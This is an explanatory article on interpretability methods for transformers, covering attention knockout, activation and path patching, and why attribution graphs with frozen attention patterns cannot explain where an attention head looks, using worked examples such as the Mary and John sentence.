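# Attention knockout and query-key path patching: testing what makes an attention head look where it does

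## What determines where an attention head looks?

Attention knockout and query-key path patching are experiments on transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. A transformer contains many attention heads, small units that carry information from one place in a text to another. Both experiments test why a head reads from some words and not others. Attention knockout blocks chosen links between words. Query-key path patching leaves the links open and changes only how one earlier part of the network affects where the head reads. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal parts to work out what it computes.

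The example throughout is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used sentences of this form in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They call the task indirect object identification and label the positions that matter: IO is "Mary", the indirect object; S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", the subject; and END is the final "to", where the model has to predict the next word. A model can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

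Suppose a head at END copies whatever name it attends to. The model gets the answer right if the head attends to IO, but the same copying produces "John" if it attends to S1 or S2. The head's *targeting*, meaning which positions it attends to, therefore determines whether the answer is right.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each position a layer adds two things to the vector it received, one from its attention heads and one from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as a plain sum, leaving normalisation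 steps aside:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have written at that position. Because these contributions are added together, an experimenter can replace one component's contribution and leave the rest alone. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at END into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities.

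An MLP acts on one position at a time, so only attention can move information between positions. Any information about "Mary" at END arrived there through attention edges, each of which carries information from one position to another in a given head and layer. Some of it may have passed through other positions on the way.

### From scores to weights

Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and so obtains three shorter vectors at every position. The query describes what the position is looking for, the key what the position offers for matching, and the value what the head will copy if it attends there. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the formula that transformers still use. For a reading position i and a position j that it might read, the attention score is

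score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the query and the key entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Each vector has d entries, 64 in the original model. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries behave like independent random numbers with variance one, the dot product has variance d, and very large scores would push the softmax into a region where it is almost flat and its gradient is too small for training.

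The softmax turns the scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / (sum of exp(score(i, m)) over all positions m)

The weights are positive and sum to one over the positions that position i can attend to. Together they form the head's attention pattern. In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero.

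If three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to each score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the weights stay the same. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between scores, and a score of 12 can't be interpreted without the others.

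It follows that a head can come to attend more to a position although nothing about that position's own score has changed. Raise the first score from 2 to 3 and its weight goes from 0.67 to 0.84. Leave it at 2, lower the second score from 1 to −1, and the first weight again ends up at 0.84. An appendix to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) puts the relation in a compact form. If a position has score s and weight α, and Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, then

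log(α / (1 − α)) = s − log Z

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the weight. It depends equally on the position's own score and on the scores of its competitors, so a full explanation of why this head looks at Mary also explains why it does not look at John.

Once the attention pattern is set, the head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream at the reading position. Elhage and colleagues show that each head in a layer adds its own output independently, even though the usual code combines the heads into one matrix multiplication.

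### Two circuits in one head

Writing the score out in terms of the residual stream x makes the division of labour visible:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

The query and key matrices act only through their product W_Qᵀ W_K, and the value and output matrices only through W_O W_V. Elhage and colleagues call the path through the first product the QK circuit, which sets the attention pattern, and the path through the second the OV circuit, which sets what the head writes from the positions it attends to. One of their examples from a one-layer model shows how separate the two circuits are. A head helps to predict both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit uses "keep" to raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because what the OV circuit writes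 from "keep" doesn't depend on which word attends to it. Many analyses use this separation to trace only the OV side, holding the attention pattern fixed at its recorded value, which is called freezing the pattern.

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and vice versa. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this property to split a score into a sum of terms, each pairing one component of the residual stream at the query position with one at the key position. They note that in the many models that use rotary position embeddings, the transformation that produces the score also depends on position, so the score contains positional information absent from the residual stream.

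A component in an earlier layer, such as another head, can influence a later head's queries, keys or values, because the later head computes all three from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Only Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, while V-composition changes what the head moves under that pattern.

Changes to the query and changes to the keys affect the attention pattern differently. If an earlier component adds a vector u to the query at END, the score of position j changes by (u · kⱼ)/√d. This amount varies with the key, so the pattern can shift. If the component instead adds u to the key at every position, all the scores for a given query change by the same (q · u)/√d, which the softmax cancels (exactly, if there are no rotary embeddings). To influence where the head looks through the keys, a component therefore has to change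 them differently at different positions.

In the running example, nothing at "Mary" (IO) or the first "John" (S1) can reflect that "John" occurs again, because those positions cannot read later tokens. If a head at END avoids "John" because it is repeated, that information must reach the head through the query at END or through keys at S2 or later. Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning when they examined the query first, and they found earlier heads that act through it.

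### Changing one thing and running the model again

An attention pattern shows where a head looked on one text. To learn what made it look there, an experimenter has to change a possible cause and see whether the pattern changes. The standard tool is activation patching, where an activation is any intermediate vector the model computes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt, called the source prompt, and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, called the base prompt, but overwrites one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The experimenter usually repeats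 this for every component of interest.

The pair of prompts determines what the test can detect. Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so a component that represents only those shared features has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it has almost no effect. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and none is the obvious answer.

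Ablation is less precise than patching, but it doesn't need a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of texts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. They suggested that later components may rely on an activation's average value as a kind of constant offset, and that zero is an arbitrary substitute for it.

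Patching can also run in two directions, which can give different results. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run (noising) tests whether the model needs the original activation. Putting activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If a behaviour requires both components A and B (an AND gate), noising either one disrupts it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough (an OR gate), noising only one doesn't disrupt the behaviour, but denoising one restores it.

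### Answer or pattern

Every such experiment needs a number to compare before and after. The most common is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The probability of the right name averaged only 49 percent, but that figure also depends on whether the model expects a name at all. The logit difference removes this effect because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. It is also close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions from different components roughly add up. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can rise because the wrong answer's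 logit fell, with no gain for the right one, so it helps to look at the two logits separately.

But the logit difference measures the model's answer, while targeting is a property of one head. A more direct readout is the head's attention pattern, such as the weight from END to IO before and after a patch. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using it to find what controls a head's attention. Wang and colleagues reported both readouts in GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues reported both in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, after altering selected components of the keys only within the QK circuit.

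The two readouts, the attention pattern and the model's answer, can disagree. A patch may pull a head's attention away from "Mary" without changing the answer, because another head supplies the name. It may also change the answer without changing the pattern, because it alters the head's values or affects the output through a path that bypasses the head. The pattern is more direct evidence of what makes the head look where it does, while the answer shows whether that affected the model's prediction.

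Even the attention pattern can hide a cause when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Against a single competitor, a lead of 6 in the score gives a weight of 0.998. Removing a third of that lead lowers the weight only to 0.98, a change that is easy to miss on a plot of attention weights but clear in the scores before the softmax.

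## Why can attribution with frozen attention patterns not explain targeting?

Patching tests one suspected cause at a time, while attribution uses a single recorded run to calculate how much each internal part contributed to the result. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent form of attribution, the attribution graph. These graphs trace the information that attention heads move between tokens, but they treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another.

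### How an attribution graph works

Most nodes in the graph are features. A single MLP neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLPs using many units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are the features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or the start of an acronym. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any one token. The graph's other nodes represent the input tokens, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors.

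To build a graph for one prompt, the researchers record a run of the original model. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add its errors back as constants, and fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their recorded values. On that prompt, the resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original.

An edge from a source feature s to a later feature t has the weight

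edge(s → t) = (activation of s) × (combined strength of the paths from s to t)

The paths run along the residual stream and through the OV circuits of attention heads. The edges into t add up to the input that determines how active t is.

This addition only works because the patterns are constant. A head's output at position i is

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · W_O W_V xⱼ

With fixed attention weights, the output is linear in the residual stream x. If a feature contributes twice as much to xⱼ, its contribution to the output doubles, regardless of the other features. When a feature reaches a later one through several heads, or a chain of heads, the contributions add up to a single edge. With the softmax active, the effect of one feature would depend on the queries and keys that other features helped to set, so there would be no single obvious way to divide the output among the features.

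Ameisen and colleagues present freezing as a way to split the work in two, following the earlier analysis by Elhage and colleagues. The first step is to explain the model's behaviour given its attention patterns, and the second is to explain the patterns. An attribution graph covers only the first step.

### The term that freezing removes

A small change somewhere upstream can alter a head's output in two ways:

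change in output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · W_O W_V (change in xⱼ) + Σⱼ (change in weight(i, j)) · W_O W_V xⱼ

The first sum covers changes in what the head copies, and the second covers changes in where it attends. Freezing the pattern sets the second sum to zero, so the derivatives of the output with respect to the head's query and keys are also zero. A component that affects the output only by changing the head's attention pattern therefore gets zero attribution, however large its effect.

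Suppose that the head at END in the Mary and John sentence attends only to those two names. Attending fully to "Mary" would add 4 to the logit difference, and attending fully to "John" would subtract 4. Suppose also that the two names would have equal attention scores, except that an earlier component writes into the query at END and puts Mary's score 2 above John's. The attention weights are then 0.88 on "Mary" and 0.12 on "John", and the head adds about 3.05 to the logit difference.

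Attribution with frozen attention patterns assigns +3.52 to "Mary", −0.48 to "John", and zero to the earlier component. But removing that component and letting the head recompute its pattern changes both attention weights to 0.5 and reduces the head's contribution from 3.05 to zero.

The two credits still add up to 3.05, so the missing cause does not show up in the total. Likewise, a whole graph's edges can account for all of a feature's input, and the graph's output can match the model's exactly, even when the graph omits every influence on the attention patterns. Passing both checks is therefore no evidence that the patterns were unimportant.

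With the softmax left in place, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the score of position m is

weight(i, m) · (vₘ − output(i))

where vₘ is what the head would write if it attended only to m. Looking more at a position matters to the extent that its content differs from what the head already writes. In the example, raising Mary's score slightly would increase the logit difference at a rate of 0.88 × (4 − 3.05), or about 0.84 per unit of score. Frozen attribution replaces this number with zero.

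A component that steers attention may still appear in a graph because it can also affect the answer by another path, but its edges measure only that other path. Ameisen and colleagues may have found an example when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the three letters, but "National" has minimal influence. The researchers suggest that the word mainly affects attention patterns, though one can't test this with the graph alone.

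### An answer that explains little

The omission matters most when the main thing to explain is why the model picked out one earlier token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains direct edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output "Sally". These edges correctly show what information moved and from where, but they don't explain why the model picked "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad", which were also in the text.

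Small attention-only models solve such prompts with a mechanism called induction, which Elhage and colleagues had already worked out. An earlier head copies information about the first "Aunt" to the next position, so the vector at "Sally" records the preceding word. At the second "Aunt", a later head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "Sally" and copies the name. The record of "Aunt" affects the answer through the later head's key, and freezing the attention patterns removes that route.

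Ameisen and colleagues therefore call the result a kind of regression, because the older analysis explained this case and the newer graph does not. A reader who knows about induction can guess the missing step here, but guessing is harder when the mechanism isn't known in advance. Their second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the tokens following "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

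The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Their interventions showed that these features were crucial. They hypothesised that the features guide attention to the right option, but said that much of the proposed mechanism was conjecture. They write that the missing attention circuits make their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

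More detail about what attention moves doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added features for the outputs of attention layers to the graphs. This showed the layer and position at which attention acted, but not how the attention patterns formed. They also trained a version of the transcoder that moves features between tokens using combinations of the original model's attention patterns, so it too takes those patterns as given. They describe the work as preliminary and say the core remaining problem is how attention patterns form.

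Freezing patterns and summing over paths also makes it hard to tell which heads are responsible for an edge in the attribution graph. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, note that a single graph edge can depend on dozens of attention components. They retrained models to use far fewer attention edges, keeping only 0.22 percent of them active in GPT-2 with little loss in prediction quality. With fewer heads behind each graph edge, the responsible ones are easier to find. But finding the head that read "Sally" does not explain why it attended to that token.

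### Why researchers still freeze the patterns

Frozen attribution is still useful because many questions are about what information attention heads move. In the acronym example, the path from "Digital" to the letter D is informative even if nobody knows why the relevant heads attended to "Digital". The method also takes little compute for the number of connections it covers. Without a second prompt, one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives every direct contribution to a chosen feature.

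Splitting an attention score into pairs of features is a larger task, because a hundred active features at each of the two positions give 10,000 possible pairs for one score in one head. Kamath and colleagues later added this decomposition, called QK attributions, to the graphs and tested it with steering experiments, but other researchers have continued to build graphs with frozen patterns.

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt by removing noise in four steps. Text and image positions in this model exchange information through shared attention layers. Across 20 target features, the text side supplied an average of 89.9 percent of the attribution at the first step and 5.4 percent at the last. Consistent with this, suppressing the features for "cat" on the text side during the first two steps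 removed the cat from 72.2 percent of the images, while suppressing them during the last two steps never did. A frozen graph can therefore show something about what information a model uses and when.

Mazur and colleagues list the QK pathway first among the things their graphs do not model. They write that the graph explains where information flows through attention, but not why the model attends where it does. They accept this restriction to keep the method tractable, and leave the causes of the attention pattern to future work as "a separate, harder problem". Even with frozen patterns, one graph took about 40 minutes on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

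They also compared 86 graphs with the original model. For each graph, they removed the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured how the others changed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Attention patterns were free to change in these runs, so the graphs predicted a fair part of the effects despite the freezing. But the researchers had selected the features by their influence in the frozen graph. A feature that acts only by changing attention patterns has no influence there, so the test could not have included it.

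The same restriction applies in other work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) both use frozen attention patterns in their graphs. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects in its graphs are exact but do not account for a feature's impact on attention patterns.

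### From contribution to cause

Frozen attribution gives queries and keys zero credit because it uses derivatives to assign credit, but another rule can give them a share. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses such a rule while also keeping the attention weights at their recorded values. When credit reaches a head, the method passes one third each to the components that built the query, the key and the value. Within each third, it divides the credit according to how much each component contributed to the score or the value.

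Wang and colleagues had already used path patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to identify a group of heads that act on the queries of the heads that copy the name. In a test on 100 prompts from this task, the new method found this group in every case, with a median rank of 1 among the earlier heads it compared. So a recorded run contains useful evidence about targeting, even without an intervention.

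But that ranking left out the model's first layer, layer 0, whose components received high credit on every prompt, whether or not the prompt posed the task. Chen and colleagues could separate these components from the rest only by comparing the original sentences with matched controls that removed the task. On the controls, the components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the credited inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer 0 components appeared about as often as before. Because the layer 0 components contributed in much the same way in both cases, their contribution can't explain what was different about the original sentences.

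Explaining targeting requires an intervention that shows which upstream change would have made the head attend elsewhere. Knowing what added to a score isn't enough, because a contribution may cancel in the softmax or be present regardless of the sentence's content. In the Mary and John calculation, removing the earlier component lowers the weight on "Mary" from 0.88 to 0.5, and that drop measures the component's effect on targeting.

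In the Aunt Sally prompt, the key at "Sally" can carry a record of the preceding word. The experimenter could replace only that record with one from a prompt in which "Cousin" precedes "Sally", leaving unchanged the value that the later head copies. Any change in attention would then come from the altered key. If the head at the second "Aunt" attends less to "Sally", the record of the preceding word helped direct it there. If its attention stays the same, something else directed it, perhaps a general tendency to attend to names. The frozen graph of the original prompt is compatible with either result.

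Like any patch, the swap tests only what differs between the two prompts, which here is the particular title. Chen and colleagues also note that each question needs its own counterfactual prompt, and not every prompt has a suitable one.

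## What does blocking an attention edge reveal about targeting?

Attention knockout, the simplest intervention on an attention edge, removes the edge and lets the model finish its computation. If the answer gets worse, the model depended on that edge. But a knockout overrides the head's targeting without changing whatever produced it, so it can't show why the head attended there. It can help answer that question only if the experimenter cuts an edge further upstream and then checks where a later head attends.

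### Cutting an edge

To test whether the model needs END to read IO in the Mary and John sentence, an experimenter sets the attention score from END to IO to minus infinity before the softmax. They can do this in one head, in every head of a layer, or in every head of several neighbouring layers. The model already hides later tokens this way, so the change only adds one entry to an existing mask.

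The rest of the run goes ahead as usual. Every later layer recomputes its queries, keys, values and attention patterns from the altered residual stream. The experimenter then compares the output with that of an undisturbed run, often using the relative change in the probability of the original answer:

relative change = (probability with the edge cut − original probability) / original probability

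A value of −0.6 means that the answer lost 60 percent of its probability.

Unlike activation patching, a knockout needs no source prompt. It also leaves the vector at "Mary" unchanged, so other positions can still read it, and END can still read it through heads where the edge is intact. The knockout therefore tests whether the model relies on information moving along a particular edge, whereas patching the vector at "Mary" would test reliance on what that vector contains.

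### Where the removed attention goes

The remaining weights still have to sum to one, so cutting an edge also changes every other weight in the same row of the pattern. Let a be the weight of the edge before the cut, and Z the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The edge contributed aZ to that sum. Without it the sum is (1 − a)Z, and each remaining weight becomes

new weight = old weight / (1 − a)

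In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cutting the edge to the third position has little effect, raising the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. Cutting the edge to the first position triples the second position's weight to 0.73, even though its score is unchanged, and raises the third position's weight to 0.27.

The head's output shifts accordingly. If v is what the head would write when attending only to the blocked position, the old output is a·v plus the contributions of the other positions. The cut removes a·v and divides the rest by 1 − a, so

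new output − old output = a / (1 − a) × (old output − v)

The factor a / (1 − a) is about 0.1 for a weight of 0.09, about 2 for a weight of 0.67, and 99 for a weight of 0.99. The effect also depends on the difference in brackets. If the blocked position held the same content as the head's average output, cutting the edge would change nothing, however large its weight.

Suppose the three positions hold "Mary", "John" and a neutral word, which add +4, −4 and 0 to the logit difference when the head attends fully to each. Before the cut, the head contributes about 1.7. Blocking its attention to "Mary" lowers that by 4.6, to −2.9. Only 2.7 of the drop comes from losing what the head copied from "Mary". The other 1.9 comes from the extra attention to "John".

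Setting value vectors to zero, a concurrent technique by Mohebbi and colleagues, changes a head's output by a different amount than attention knockout does, although Geva and colleagues, who proposed knockout, describe the blocking effect as the same. Zeroing the value at "Mary" removes the 2.7 but leaves the weights unchanged, so the head's contribution falls only to −1.0. An experimenter would therefore get a smaller estimate of how much the copied content matters than from a knockout.

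### The first knockouts

Geva and colleagues used the method to study how models recall facts. A typical query was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They tested the largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 XL, on 1,209 queries and the larger GPT-J on 1,199, keeping only queries that the model answered correctly. In each run, they blocked the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the remaining words, which express the relation ("is owned by"). They did this in every head across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the model.

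Cutting the attention edges from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. For the other words, the largest drops were 35 to 45 percent and came in earlier layers. This order held wherever the subject appeared in the sentence. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

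They also tested which part of the subject mattered by leaving attention to one subject token open in GPT-2 XL and blocking attention to the rest. The answer typically lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability when the last subject token was blocked, and usually survived when that token was left open. This makes sense because only the last subject token can attend to all the others.

Part of the 60 percent drop comes from blocking the first token of the prompt, which lowered the answer's probability substantially whichever word was there. When Geva and colleagues left that token readable, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank to 40 percent. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the other words shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5 percent.

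They attribute this to a positional bias in GPT-like models. The formula for the output shift suggests how cutting the edge could do damage when there is such a bias. If a head keeps 0.9 of its weight on the first token, cutting that edge multiplies all its other weights by ten. The head then writes a large amount of content from tokens that normally get little weight. The drop would then reflect this disturbance as well as the loss of any information that the first token supplied.

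A heavily weighted edge can also be unnecessary. Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. From layer 31 of its 36 layers, the last position attends strongly to the video. Most of that attention goes to a few video tokens that act as attention sinks, which attract attention for reasons unrelated to their content. Blocking attention from the last position to all video tokens from layer 31 onwards left accuracy on four-option questions unchanged at 42.24 percent. The attention pattern alone would have suggested that the model was using information from the video just before it answered.

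### How many layers to cut

Blocking an edge in one layer leaves it open in all the others. If the experimenter blocks the edge between END and the subject in layer 20, END may already have attended to the subject in layer 10. END may also get the information indirectly, from a token in between that attended to the subject earlier. Blocking the edge across a wider window of layers closes more of these routes, but shows less precisely where the information moves.

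Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers and found the same two stages in almost every case. The exception was GPT-2 XL with a one-layer window, where blocking the relation words had no significant effect. They took this as a hint that the model processes the relation over several layers. Wider windows also caused larger drops, as expected when the model loses more connections, so drops from windows of different widths are not comparable. They acknowledge that even a wide window can't rule out leakage through earlier layers.

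Suharitdamrong and colleagues compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers on questions about who is speaking in a video. With one or three layers, the drops were shallow and noisy because the model could easily bypass the block. With eleven, the drop spread over so much of the network that they could no longer see where the information transfer ended. Seven and nine both gave clear results. They chose seven, which is a little under a fifth of the model's depth and about the same share as Geva and colleagues used.

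Window size mattered less in *Instruction Anchor* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, along with an instruction to follow one of them. Blocking the instruction tokens from attending to the image or the text did much more harm than blocking the generated answer from attending to them directly. The researchers blocked attention across a window of three layers by default. Varying the window for Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed the size of the effects slightly but not the conclusions.

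The two results are compatible. *Instruction Anchor* ranks a few routes by importance, and a large gap between routes can persist when the window changes. Suharitdamrong and colleagues wanted to know the layers in which each route starts and stops, which a wide window obscures. A claim about targeting needs the same precision about layers, because the cut has to come before the head whose pattern it is supposed to explain.

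Both studies rely on an extension of the original method. Geva and colleagues cut only edges into the last position. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) also cuts edges between other groups of tokens, such as those that let question tokens attend to image tokens. In the models tested, information from the image enters the question tokens first and reaches the last position from there. Geva and colleagues call the attending position the source, while the 2024 paper uses that word for the position being attended to.

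### Cutting edges in single heads

Cutting an edge in every head across several layers doesn't show which heads were responsible. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) cut edges in two or three heads at a time. They asked the model, for example, which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on Feng Shui: the Chinese person, the Caucasian American, or either. They measured how much the model shifts away from "either" when one person has the cultural identity associated with the topic, compared with when neither does, and they call the average shift the binding strength.

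They first looked for heads whose attention from the identity ("the Chinese person") back to the item ("Feng Shui") distinguished the two kinds of prompt. They found two or three such heads in each of four model families. They then cut the edges from the associated identity to the item in those heads only. Binding strength fell by 9 to 23 percent across eight models, two from each family, one with instruction tuning and one without.

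Two controls help interpret this number. Floro and Benedetto cut the edges from the other, unrelated identity to the item in the same heads. In the instruction-trained models, this raised binding strength by 5 to 6 percent, so interfering with these heads does not by itself weaken binding. They also repeated the original cut in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, 100 times for each of the four instruction-trained models. The average change was close to zero, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads. The 847 prompt pairs cover only 66 cultural items, and pairs about the same item are not independent, so they ran their significance tests on per-item averages.

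The random draws are an imperfect control because Floro and Benedetto did not match the random heads for how strongly they attended from the identity to the item. If a head gives that edge a weight near zero, a / (1 − a) is also near zero, and cutting the edge has almost no effect. The comparison therefore shows that the selected heads matter more than typical heads in those layers, but not that they matter more than other heads with equally strong edges. Cutting the selected heads' edges also left most of the binding strength in place, so these edges carry only part of the effect.

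Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, used control edges more extensively. They studied Laya, a model that chooses between options, each written as a short name followed by a description. Laya places a marker token before each option and scores the option at that marker. To test whether Laya relies on the name or the description, they paired each name with another option's description. On 320 such items, a version they had fine-tuned picked the option with the correct name, and therefore the wrong description, 66.9 percent of the time.

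Stopping each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this figure to 16.2 percent. Stopping it from reading the description in the same layers raised the figure to 86.2 percent. Khan and colleagues also cut six other kinds of edge, including those from the markers to the question, to the text and to the other options, but this changed the figure by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window they used. General damage to those layers therefore doesn't explain the large drop. They had predicted that the model would read the names in the first third of the network. This was one of nine predictions that failed, out of the twelve they could score.

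These cuts covered all 16 heads of each layer. To test individual heads, Khan and colleagues switched to mean ablation of a head's whole output. No single head changed the figure by more than 8.8 points. On the two question types not used to select the heads, ablating the ten most influential heads lowered the figure from 75.0 to 66.9 percent, while ablating ten random heads lowered it to 73.6 percent on average across five random sets. Name reading seems to be spread over many heads.

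Across 448 heads, how much a head attended to the names was almost unrelated to the effect of ablating it (rank correlation 0.01). But mean ablation removes everything a head writes, including information it read from other positions, so this comparison does not isolate the name edges. Khan and colleagues also warn that knockouts and ablations create activations that did not occur in training, and that their items are synthetic and come from a single model family.

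### When the answer hides where a head looks

Their results also show that the model's answer can be a misleading guide to targeting. With the names in their proper places, cutting the name edges in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy only from 90.3 to 90.0 percent. The markers were using the names, but accuracy barely changed because the descriptions pointed to the same options and were enough by themselves. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, on a larger set of 951 questions, the same cut lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 61.5 percent.

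Another version of Laya had also trained on examples with shuffled names. It followed a misplaced name on 11.2 percent of the items, and cutting the name edges reduced this to 4.7 percent. The training had changed which information the model followed much more than where the markers attended. When Khan and colleagues cut the description edges instead, the model followed the names on 55.9 percent of the items, so the small effect of cutting the name edges did not mean that the markers ignored the names. The markers' attention to their own names also had nearly the same profile across layers as in the other version, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

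Reading the attention pattern instead avoids this problem, but only if the experimenter cuts an edge in an earlier layer than the head being studied. If the cut edge belongs to that head, its new attention weights follow from the old ones by the formula above.

### Cutting upstream and watching a later head

Suppose a knockout in a head at END shows that the model needs the edge to "Mary". The score on that edge came from the query at END and the key at "Mary", both computed before the cut. The knockout gives the same result whether the head attended to "Mary" because "John" occurs twice, because "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, or for some other reason.

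A different cut can test the explanation that involves repetition. If information about the repetition reaches END through attention to S2, then cutting the edge from END to S2 in earlier layers should keep that information from later heads. If the cut makes the later heads that attend to names shift their attention from "Mary" towards "John", the earlier edge helped to direct that attention.

This experiment isolates the query almost completely. In a language model, no earlier position can attend to END, so blocking END's attention leaves the residual stream at every earlier position unchanged. The keys and values at "Mary" and at both occurrences of "John" therefore stay the same in every layer. If a later head at END attends differently to them, the change must come through its query. The one exception is that END's own key may also change, which can affect how much END attends to itself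 but not its relative attention to the names.

The window must stop before the heads under study. Otherwise the experimenter also cuts those heads' own edges to S2, and renormalisation raises their weights on the other positions. Measuring the ratio of the weights on IO and S1 guards against this mistake. Renormalisation divides both weights by the same number, so any change in their ratio comes from the query.

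If the pattern stays the same, the edge may still contribute to it. Information from S2 could have reached END through "gave", "a" or "drink", the words between them. Later components may also compensate for the blocked edge. A stricter test would block these indirect routes too, but it would disturb more of the model.

Wang and colleagues used patching rather than cutting edges to investigate what directs these heads in GPT-2 small. Suharitdamrong and colleagues, Floro and Benedetto, and Khan and colleagues report their knockouts as changes in the model's output, so their results show which edges matter but not what led the heads to use them. For instance, Floro and Benedetto selected heads by where they attend, but the knockout doesn't identify what in the query at "the Chinese person" matches the key at "Feng Shui".

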